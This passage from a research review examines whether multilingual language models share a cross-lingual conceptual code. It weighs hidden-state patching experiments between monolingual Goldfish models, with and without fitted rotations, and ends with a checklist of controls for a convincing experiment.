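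An edit can make a model's representations more similar across languages than they originally were, especially if it changes many layers and positions. Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning improved slightly when they removed language-specific directions, but the edit may have had this effect. The result would then show what the model can do after the edit, not how it reasoned before. The best safeguard is to measure alignment across languages in the original model and check whether its later layers can use the edited states without loss.

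### Patching between models that share nothing

These problems concern edits within one model. Experiments on separate models raise a harder question, because those models could not have learned a common space. Goldfish is a family of small language models, each trained on one language. The models have the same design but different vocabularies, weights and training texts.

The 2026 ICLR workshop paper *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* reports that hidden states copied from one monolingual Goldfish model into another, without any mapping, moved predictions in the direction their meaning would suggest, most strongly in early and intermediate layers. If that is right, a successful patch between languages without any mapping is not by itself evidence that a model learned a shared space from multilingual training.

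Zhou and colleagues, who also used Goldfish models, got a different result. They took the hidden state at a country's name in an English prompt about its capital and copied it into a prompt about another country in a French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese model. The 30 countries gave 870 pairs per language. They counted a patch as successful if it made the first country's capital more probable. Random disturbance should therefore succeed about half the time, and random vectors with realistic statistics did. Unmodified English states succeeded clearly less often.

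The English states worked much better after a rotation. Zhou and colleagues fitted one rotation per layer to the two models' states for parallel sentences:

$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \|XW - Y\|_F^2$$

The rows of *X* and *Y* are the states for a sentence and its translation. Requiring $W^\top W = I$ allows *W* to rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. The rotated states succeeded in 66 to 85% of cases, compared with 76 to 98% for donors from the receiving model. The researchers fitted the rotation to whole sentences, with no reference to capitals, so it could not have contained the answers. The rotated states also beat random vectors on six other kinds of fact between English and German, though three of those tests were small.

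The standard for success is modest, since an edit only has to make the donor's capital more probable, not make it the model's answer. The researchers also chose the best starting layer for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the German figure was 80% instead of 85%. Still, English text mixed into the non-English training data is unlikely to explain the successful edits, since at most 0.1% of the lines in the main non-English texts were English.

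The two results on plain states conflict. There is no obvious reason for separately trained models to use the same coordinates, so the failure that Zhou and colleagues report is expected. If the workshop result holds up, the models' common design or starting weights may give them partly matching coordinates. Repeating both tests with models that started from different random weights could settle this.

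If Zhou and colleagues are right, similar geometry and transfer through a fitted rotation can both arise because languages describe the same world. The success of a fitted mapping between languages would therefore not be evidence of a shared code, even inside a multilingual model. Transfer without a mapping requires common coordinates, which separate training did not produce. The plain patches by Dumas and colleagues and by Körner and colleagues, which use no mapping, therefore remain evidence that languages share a code within one model.

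Boguraev and colleagues found that grammatical directions transfer better between languages with similar grammar. Zhou and colleagues found that the geometry of separate models is also more similar for such languages, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between grammatical distance and similarity. Better transfer may therefore reflect similarities between the languages themselves rather than how much of a latent space they share, although the transfer of an unrotated direction is still evidence of common coordinates.

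The natural control is to run the same edit in three settings: within a multilingual model, between separate monolingual models, and between those monolingual models after a rotation. If unrotated states transfer clearly better within the multilingual model than between the monolingual ones, joint training has contributed something. Trying a rotation inside the multilingual model would also help show whether its languages share one code. If English and German do, rotating the English states should improve the results little. If the model instead holds two rotated copies of the same structure, patches should work badly without the rotation and well with it.

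### What a convincing experiment would include

No experiment so far meets all of these requirements:

- Donors come from several languages, none of them the recipient's input or output language, and the correct answer is not spelled like any donor word.
- The edited state stays close to the normal range, or the researchers report how the effect changes with the strength of the edit.
- A same-language donor shows that the edit can work at that position and layer, while an unrelated or shuffled donor shows that content matters.
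- The scoring covers whole answers as well as the margin between candidate words, with ordinary processing as the comparison.
- Removing the proposed shared part from an unedited run makes the model worse at the task.
- Any learned mapping is as simple as possible, works on concepts and languages outside its training data, and fails in an untrained model.
- The same edit works better within the multilingual model than between matched monolingual models.
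- For claims about reasoning, the edit changes an intermediate result that the model must still use to reach an answer absent from both original runs.
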